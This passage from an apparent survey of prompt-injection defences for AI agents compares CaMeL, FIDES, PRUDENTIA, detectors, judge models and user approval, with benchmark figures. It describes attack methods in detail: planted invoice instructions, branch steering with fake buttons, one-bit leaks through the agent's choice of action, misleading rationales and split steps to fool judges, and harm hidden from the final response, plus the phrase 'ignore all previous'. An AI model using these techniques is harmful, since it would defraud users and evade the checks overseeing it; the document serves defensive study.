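An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with a capability, which records the value's source and permitted readers. In this program, `address` comes from `notes`, so it inherits the tag of `notes`. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. A policy for `send_email` might require the user's approval unless the recipient is trusted. Under this policy, if outsiders can edit the notes, the interpreter asks the user before it sends the document.

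CaMeL would probably stop S-1 before checking any policy. The privileged model receives only the bookkeeper's request, so its program has no line that sends client invoices to a stranger. An instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't add lines to the program. As long as the policies and tags are correct, this protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction.

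Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues as saying that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. A published reply, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), reports that CaMeL completes 67% of the benchmark's tasks, a figure from the first months after CaMeL's release. Other researchers have since measured lower completion rates in their own runs. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw. Costa and colleagues' undefended GPT-4o agent completed about 82% of the tasks, although in a different test set-up.

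*MetaPermit* (2026) explains how an agent can be both very secure and very unhelpful. In its tests, CaMeL resisted the attack but produced no usable result in 5,581 cases. In 4,706 of them (84%), the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. CaMeL needs the privileged model to write one complete, valid program, and the model in these tests, MiniMax-M2.7, often failed to do so. An agent that stops early resists attacks because it takes few actions, so an attack success rate of zero means little without the completion rate.

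### FIDES

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop. The model chooses one call at a time and can change its plan as it learns more. The software keeps a running label for the context and handles each step as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It shows the model any field that would not make the context's label more restrictive, and stores the others in variables. The model might see an email's date but only a variable name for its body.
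2. The model can pass a variable to a tool by name. The software fills in the value, which keeps its own label, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument.
3. The model can ask a quarantined model a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the labels of everything used to produce it.
4. The model can ask to see a variable. The software then adds the contents to the context and makes the context's label more restrictive to match.
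5. Before every tool call, the software checks the labels against the policy.

Letting the agent look inside a variable makes data-dependent tasks possible, but the agent may lose the use of some tools afterwards. FIDES can reduce this loss by limiting what a variable can contain. For example, the planning model needs only a yes or a no to find out whether an email contains a meeting request. The software can force the quarantined model to answer in that form and label the answer as carrying at most one bit. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction, although an attacker could still turn a no into a yes.

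Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | GPT-4o, undefended | GPT-4o, label checks only | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, undefended | o1, label checks only | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
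| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

FIDES recovers part of what label checks alone lose, and it recovers more with o1, which reasons before answering and makes better use of variables. FIDES did worse than plain label checks on travel because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context, so hiding text from the model only hindered it. In banking, many of the failures were intentional, because some tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

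No attack succeeded against FIDES with GPT-4o and the policy checks on. When Costa and colleagues turned the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the model was not enough by itself. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected them after reading the logs. Across their tests, they found that the scoring had wrongly counted calls that the software blocked, harmless actions that the policy allows, and attacks that only changed the agent's wording, such as getting it to recommend a particular place to visit. Excluding wording changes is reasonable for a test of tool calls, but a misleading recommendation could still matter to the user.

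One banking task shows that an agent can satisfy the policy and still act on poor grounds. The agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the model went by the amounts, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The software allowed the change because the context was still labelled trusted, meaning that no outsider's text had influenced the decision.

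Microsoft (2026) announced in May that it had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature.

### Successors from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to these defences. Real products often ask the user before every consequential action. Those comparisons let the undefended agent act as though the user had approved everything, while the defended agent had to finish without any approvals. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting the approvals, so that a task counts towards "TCR@k" if the agent completes it with at most $k$ of them.

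PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES in which the model is given the labels and policies and can plan around them. The model must state why it needs to see a variable before it requests access. It can also request that the user endorse untrusted text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If a colleague emails a to-do list of ten items that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

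These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Label checks only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

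By this measure, label tracking makes an agent more useful, because it can skip questions that the labels already settle. The results describe normal use without attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and refuse any harmful call that reached them, so the AgentDojo results do not test whether people would do so.

Endorsement is the riskiest of the changes. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list in the email, a user who skims and endorses the email also approves that item. Approving each action separately is tedious, but the user sees each action before it happens.

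Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote, so they were an easy test for a defence that hides such text.

Agents that operate a computer from screenshots are harder to protect because they cannot know in advance what will appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes one program with branches for all the screens it expects. A quarantined model looks at the screen, and its answer selects the branch. An attacker can use a fake button to make the agent take a dangerous branch of its own plan, which is called branch steering.

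*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested branch steering on 101 tasks. The two-model split reduced the attack's success rate only from 94.4% against ordinary agents to 89.5%. The paper's defence, COBRA, fixes in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks. The same researchers built the test and the defence, so the result needs independent checking.

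*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a notation for stating the order in which events must happen. CaMeL checks its policies at each call, whereas CaMeLoT is meant to check the program before it runs. CaMeLoT also covers liveness, the property that a required event eventually happens. Labels can only forbid actions, so they cannot prevent unsafe control actions in which the agent withholds a command, such as leaving a genuine invoice unpaid (UCA-4). A liveness rule could prevent some of these.

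### Costs in tokens, time and upkeep

Splitting the work between models adds calls and text to process. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. CaMeL used more tokens than any other defence compared.

Kolluri and colleagues estimated that an average banking task with GPT-4o costs 0.38 US cents with label checks only, 1.54 cents with FIDES and 3.86 cents with PRUDENTIA. For office work, the figures were 1.04, 1.67 and 3.92 cents. PRUDENTIA was about four to ten times as expensive as label checks alone, though still cheap compared with a bookkeeper's time. The researchers did not try to reduce these costs. The extra steps also take time, and Tallam and Miller estimate that a quarantined model checking ten emails one after another could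 take more than ten seconds.

Somebody also has to write and update the policies, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge in a passage that Willison quotes. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage it, since he has trouble with such rules himself after two decades in application security. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules, and recommend writing the rules in a special policy language with reusable parts.

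Tallam and Miller would also sort actions into three tiers. Reading public or openly labelled data would need only a basic check, changing something within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need the full checks. Most of the studio assistant's actions would still need the full checks, since it mostly handles email and payments. The tiers could also reopen S-3 if a developer classed fetching a web page as reading.

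### What the labels take for granted

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted. Tallam and Miller object that an attacker can use phishing or a chat message to get a user to paste in a harmful prompt. They suggest screening requests for suspicious links and phrases such as "ignore all previous", but an attacker can avoid those phrases.

FIDES and PRUDENTIA also trust tool descriptions, so a rug pull would give the planning model an attacker's instructions labelled as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues say PRUDENTIA is not meant to stop attacks through tool descriptions.

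The labels also have to be right. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but the email may have been shared more widely. In their tests, they labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave a clear baseline, but it also meant the labels covered every attack in the test. A company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP servers declare labels, which would give the company a starting point if the servers can be trusted.

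A rule that seems sensible can also produce a wrong label. Mail servers can confirm that an email came from the supplier's domain, so the studio might trust any supplier's email that passes this test. The email that the intruder sent from the supplier's mailbox would pass, and the assistant would treat its text as trusted.

### Leaks through the choice of action

Even correct labels do not cover everything an outsider can learn. Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose an agent takes a certain series of steps, and let $g$ be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. Take any two states of the data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets, which they write as $d_1 =_L d_2$. Explicit secrecy requires that

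$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

The definition requires the public results to stay the same if the agent takes the same steps with different secrets. It holds the steps fixed, so it does not cover what someone could learn from which steps the agent took.

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant to open a debt collector's website if a certain client's payment is overdue. The address is the same every time and contains nothing private. But the website's owner can see whether a request arrives, so an owner who knows the rule learns whether the payment is overdue.

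*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) constructs an attack of this kind on a two-model agent with CaMeL-style tags. The agent's plan sends an outsider the number 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and 0 if it gives the other. Injected text makes that answer depend on the user's private notes. Because the number sent is a constant from the plan rather than a value from the notes, the tags do not cause the software to block it. Each choice reveals one bit, and a plan that repeats it can reveal more.

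Tallam and Miller list other signals that an outsider could observe. If a program fetches a page as many times as a secret number, the website's log reveals that number. An error that occurs only for certain secrets reveals one bit each time, and the time a step takes can do the same. They suggest that the interpreter block state-changing calls, or ask the user, inside any loop whose length depends on a secret.

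Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce a stronger property that would prevent leaks through the choice of steps. Enforcing it would in effect stop an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after reading something secret. Their decision is sensible for an office assistant, since stealing a client list one bit at a time would be very slow. It is less sensible if the secret is a single bit, such as whether a company has accepted a takeover offer.

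### Correctly labelled false data

Labels record where data came from, and a false account number in S-2 comes from the same place as a true one. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the policy for the money-sending tool checks only whether the model chose the call in a trusted context and ignores the labels of the arguments. Under that policy, FIDES could carry out the fraud in S-2 as follows:

1. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's invoice. The context is trusted.
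2. The software hides the text of the invoice in a variable.
3. The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount, which go into new variables labelled untrusted.
4. The planning model calls the payment tool with those variables. It has seen no untrusted text, so the call passes.

The money goes to the intruder unless the payment service has a check of its own. CaMeL can also enforce a stricter policy that requires the account number to be trusted as well. Like the origin rule considered alongside C-2, this policy would also block genuine payments, so the studio would still need its list of confirmed accounts. The software could then take the account number from that list and use the invoice only to find out which supplier to pay and how much.

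Limits on data flow don't prevent S-4 either. The assistant's morning summary has to draw on strangers' emails, and Costa and colleagues note that one of those emails could contain instructions to produce an empty summary. The quarantined model might comply. The summary would still be correctly labelled untrusted, as it is every morning, so the label would not show the bookkeeper that the supplier's warning was missing.

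## Detectors, model training and human approval

Limits on privileges and data flow leave many things exposed, including the studio's morning summary. Developers therefore add safeguards that make a successful injection less likely but do not rule it out. They run a classifier over tool outputs, train the model not to treat those outputs as instructions, have a second model check proposed actions, or ask the user for approval.

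A safeguard's position in the control structure determines whether hostile text can reach it. A safeguard that receives the same text as the agent may fail when the agent does.

| Safeguard | Place in the control structure | Does hostile text reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Feedback path, between the tool and the model | Yes, because its job is to process that text |
| Instruction ranking | Control algorithm, inside the model | Yes, in the same context as the user's request |
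| Judge model | Control path, between the tool call and its effect | Always through the call's arguments, and in full if the judge also reads the context |
| User approval | Higher controller | Indirectly, through any description the agent wrote |

### Detectors

A detector scores each tool output for how much it resembles an attack, and the software withholds or flags anything above a threshold. Some detectors work on the text, and others, called probes, work on the vectors inside the agent's model. Ye and colleagues used a classifier on such vectors to measure which role a passage had.

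A detector has no tools, so an attacker who fools it gains only a wrong score. The harm comes when the agent reads the text the detector let through, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack after Microsoft's classifier passed the attacker's email.

False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose the studio receives 10,000 emails a year, ten of which contain planted instructions, and a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about ten emails with planted instructions and 100 harmless ones, so about ten of every 11 alarms are false. If the software withholds what it flags, the supplier's genuine warning about the break-in could be among the 100, and the user would miss it, as in S-4.

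Truong-Le and colleagues found little evidence that safeguards of any type work. They matched attacks with the safeguards that researchers had proposed against them and found that nobody had tested 57.9% of the 660 pairs. They rated protection as strong in 11.5% of the 278 tested pairs and limited in half. Two of the limited cases were detectors. One screened tool descriptions for hidden instructions. The other looked for statistically improbable text in a poisoned document store, so it would probably miss a false record written fluently.

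A detector also protects only the channel it monitors. Chu argues, with a proof sketch, that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. For example, a filter on tool responses never processes the tool descriptions the agent loads at the start, or a note the agent saved last month.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to rank instructions by where they come from. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, and text in a tool output has no authority of its own. A model that has learned this ranking should treat the line in the S-1 invoice that asks for client invoices as part of the invoice and continue with its task. The ranking is only a learned convention, like the role markers it relies on.

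OpenAI's scores show that the lower part of the ranking is harder to teach. On 7 October 2026 the company reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect injections therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct attempts (2.87% against 0.01%), though this is only a rough comparison of the two channels because the tests may differ in difficulty.

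More training examples should help, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a way to produce them. To find weaknesses before release, the company used self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing, to train a model to attack other models. OpenAI says its earlier methods could not keep up with the models, and that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

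Pant and colleagues object that training covers a finite number of phrasings. An automated attacker makes that number much larger, but training still leaves out any phrasing the attacker does not generate.

### A second model that checks actions

A judge model receives a proposed tool call and returns a decision to allow it, block it or refer it to the user. It runs after the agent has read the hostile text, so it can stop an attack that arrived through an unscreened channel.

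The designer has to decide what input the judge receives. A judge given the agent's whole context has all the evidence, but the planted text can mislead it too. Limiting its input to the user's request and the proposed call makes it harder to attack, since an attacker's words can then reach it only in the call's arguments, such as the body of an email. But this also removes evidence the judge may need. In S-2, its input would show that the user asked the assistant to pay the day's invoices and that the assistant is paying one, with no sign that anything is wrong.

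The agent's explanation of its own action is poor evidence for a judge deciding whether to approve it. Truong-Le and colleagues note that a misleading rationale can get a harmful action past a model or a human approver, and so can splitting the attack into steps that each look harmless. For example, the assistant might ask to save a "corrected" account number for the paper supplier, and an hour later ask to pay the supplier's saved account.

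Judges can also err without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues consider using a model to check the calendar agent's outgoing emails for private details. The model might fail to flag a sensitive appointment title, and it might block harmless emails. In some of the systems they review, a model turns written policies into checks that ordinary code can run, so the model makes its judgement before any hostile text arrives.

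Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar judge. Its Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check and has been the default since mid-August 2026, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%.

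A result of zero still leaves room for a real failure rate. If $n$ independent trials produce no success, the highest rate $p$ that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is about 0.4% for 720 trials. But if those trials are 72 scenarios run ten times each, they do not test 720 different attacks, and the limit for 72 trials is about 4%. Both limits assume that real attackers resemble the ones in the test. Defences that did well against fixed attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt, so the US standards agency NIST recommends that evaluations adapt as well.

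### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used for many of the Progent, CaMeL and FIDES results, dates from 2024. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counts 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in AgentDojo. Each security case combines one of the tasks with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of recent transactions, one of which has a payment reference containing an instruction to send money elsewhere.

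AgentDojo measures usefulness as well as security. It reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during an attack, and how many attackers reach their goal. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, so an attack could stop the agent from completing the user's task whether or not the attacker succeeded. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogue, 24 report only safety.

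### What an attack success rate leaves out

A single attack success rate does not show how close an attack came to succeeding. An agent may never open the poisoned file, may read the instruction and ignore it, or may try to obey and choose the wrong tool. All of these count as failed attacks, but the last agent becomes dangerous once it runs on a better model. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore tracks injections stage by stage. WASP, a 2025 test of web agents, found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases and described much of the remaining protection as "security by incompetence".

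The rate also weights every success equally, so a planted instruction that mislabels a post counts as much as one that empties an account. Li and colleagues found only two benchmarks that explicitly weight harm by severity. NIST suggests looking at results for each attack task as well as the average, which at least lets an analyst pick out the tasks that match a loss on their own list. For the studio, those would be tests of payments and of sending files to strangers.

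Attacks that take effect later need separate tests. Chu found no benchmark that covers them, but Li and colleagues list seven that deal mainly with memory and stored state. In one of these, AgentLAB, long-running attacks on the earlier model GPT-5.1 succeeded about 70% of the time on average. A low attack success rate in single-session tests is therefore weak evidence that an assistant that keeps notes is secure. Tests made up of planted instructions also do not cover S-2, however well the agent scores.

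### Whether benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance. Kendall's $W$, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because only two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test indirect injection. The other two measure whether a model helps with harmful requests and whether it breaks rules to reach a target. A model could easily do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Ten of the 12 models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so it barely distinguishes between them.

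The AgentDojo figures also look doubtful. The reported attack success rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 0% on InjecAgent but 100% on AgentDojo, although Shi and colleagues measured only 6.8% on AgentDojo for an older, undefended Claude model. Li and colleagues think that very capable models follow every instruction, including planted ones. However, they calculated the rate by subtracting a security score from one. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the results, and the reported 100% should be 0%. Someone would have to rerun the test to find out.

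Benchmarks can also disagree about a single type of attack. Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. The attackers wrote to the models directly, so the result only suggests what might happen with tool outputs.

### Results for models from 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks. The cards are hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed what four companies had published by mid-2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results for different numbers of attack attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connectors to other services. Meta tested on AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

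Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public attack competitions, has a benchmark for indirect injection that allows some comparison. The table gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | Developer | Reported | 1 attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | – | 2.6% |
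| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | July 2026 | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | – | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | December 2026 | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | December 2026 | – | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | December 2026 | – | 94.3% |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the December figures from Gray Swan's publication. Gray Swan's benchmark has since reached version 2.0, so the July and December figures may come from different tests.

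The December results are more independent. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers cannot train on them. iAfrica reports that the company funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst in the table.

The gap between 2% and 94% matters more to the studio than the differences among the leading models. A firm that runs an openly available model on its own computers, perhaps to keep client data in-house, may be choosing one that follows the instructions of nearly every determined attacker.

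Resistance also depends on what the agent operates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which by the calculation above is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Agents that work from screenshots have done much worse. Superalign relays Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attacker succeeded in 17.8% of cases with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on, 200 attempts still succeeded in 57.1% of cases. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts never succeeded, with or without the safeguards. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the safeguards' apparent benefit may come from just three scenarios.

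Public competitions test models against motivated attackers. Gray Swan ran one with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. A larger competition in November 2026 recorded 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. That figure includes both planted instructions and direct attempts to get forbidden answers, so it cannot be used as the success rate for indirect injection.

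### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a safeguard stops 99% of injection attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$ chance of succeeding at least once.

Independence means that one failure tells the attacker nothing about the next attempt, and this is an assumption. The published figures show that it does not hold exactly:

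| Model | 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Every measured rate is below the prediction, most likely because some test cases are harder than others. If case $i$ out of $m$ has its own chance $p_i$, the average result is

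$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^n$$

which is never more than the simple formula gives for the average $p$. In the extreme case, 1% of attacks always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who repeats a failed attack 100 times gains nothing.

The simple formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises $p$ as they go. Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In the November competition, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, with an average of about 133 successes each, so the overall rate of 2.8% overstates the danger from most of them and understates the danger from the rest.

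Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker with many targets. If 100,000 assistants each read one hostile email with a 0.2% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 200, whether or not the outcomes are related. If all the emails use the same wording, the actual number could be zero or many thousands. Changing models gives only partial protection. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks in Gray Swan's competitions also worked on other models.

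### Approval by the user

Asking the user for approval adds a controller that planted instructions can't command directly. Even if an invoice has misled the assistant, the user can refuse the payment. Approval suits actions that are hard to reverse, and the payment service can enforce it without trusting the model.

The weakness of human approval is that users get used to giving it and may stop checking, as Doshi and colleagues, OpenAI and Invariant Labs all describe. Doshi and colleagues also report that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight. These are observations, not measurements, so they do not show how often users approve something without checking it.

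The share of requests that users approve would not show whether they are paying attention. Suppose the studio's assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, or about 10,000 times in a working year, and ten of those requests are harmful. A bookkeeper who clicks "approve" every time makes the right decision 99.9% of the time and lets every attack through. To measure attention, the studio would have to insert harmful test requests and count how many the bookkeeper refuses.

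Evaluations of other defences have had to rely on guesses about how users behave, with a careless user in the Progent tests and a faultless one in the PRUDENTIA tests. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between, and the same user may be more careful at some times than at others.

In S-5, the bookkeeper reads the request carefully, but attention alone does not help because the request shows only the assistant's description of the payment. Approval helps only if the user sees the real action, as C-5 requires. Even then, the user needs the list of confirmed accounts to know whether a new account is the right one.

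Checking the assistant's work afterwards has the same limit. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to see only an agent's final response. In their competition, attackers had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in that response. At the studio, a reply that the invoices are done would look the same whether or not the assistant had also sent client files to a stranger. The bookkeeper would find out only from the mail server's record of sent messages.

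With fewer approval requests, the user could give each one more attention. Doshi and colleagues propose prompting the user only when a decision may lead to an actual loss. Those cases can come from the list of unsafe control actions, which should include a first payment to an account but not opening an email. Label tracking can reduce the number of requests further, as it did for PRUDENTIA.

Auto Mode goes further and has a model make routine decisions. The model's attention doesn't decline over thousands of requests, as a person's does, but the text that misled the agent may also mislead the model.

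### Several layers together

Anthropic's case for these safeguards depends on combining them, so no single layer has to be perfect. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that "strong model alignment, combined with prompt injection probes, combined with Auto Mode" reduces the attack success rate to about zero. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

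How much a combination helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If the same well-written email fools every layer, 10% do. In general, when layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of attacks,

$$P(\text{all layers miss}) \le \min(m_1, m_2, m_3)$$

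and nothing better is certain without knowing how the misses overlap. Cherny's layers are at least in different places. Alignment changes the control algorithm, the probes watch the model's internal vectors, and Auto Mode checks actions on the control path. But the first two depend on the same model's handling of the same text, so their misses could overlap a good deal. An added layer is worth most when it uses information that the attacker did not write, such as the studio's list of confirmed accounts.

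These safeguards also cover harm that the hard limits allow, such as an email instructing the assistant to produce an empty summary. A model that ignores the instruction prevents the harm, and a detector that flags the email at least gives the bookkeeper a reason to open the inbox. Both also help against the stranger's email that gets the assistant to accept a quote, if the studio lets the assistant reply without asking.

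Doshi and colleagues warn that even unlikely failures may be unacceptable where customer data or medical records are at stake. An analyst can apply that standard to each loss separately. The studio might accept a 2% chance that a determined attacker spoils a morning summary, since the bookkeeper can still read the inbox directly. It has much less reason to accept the same chance of a stranger obtaining its client files, because it could not undo the disclosure.
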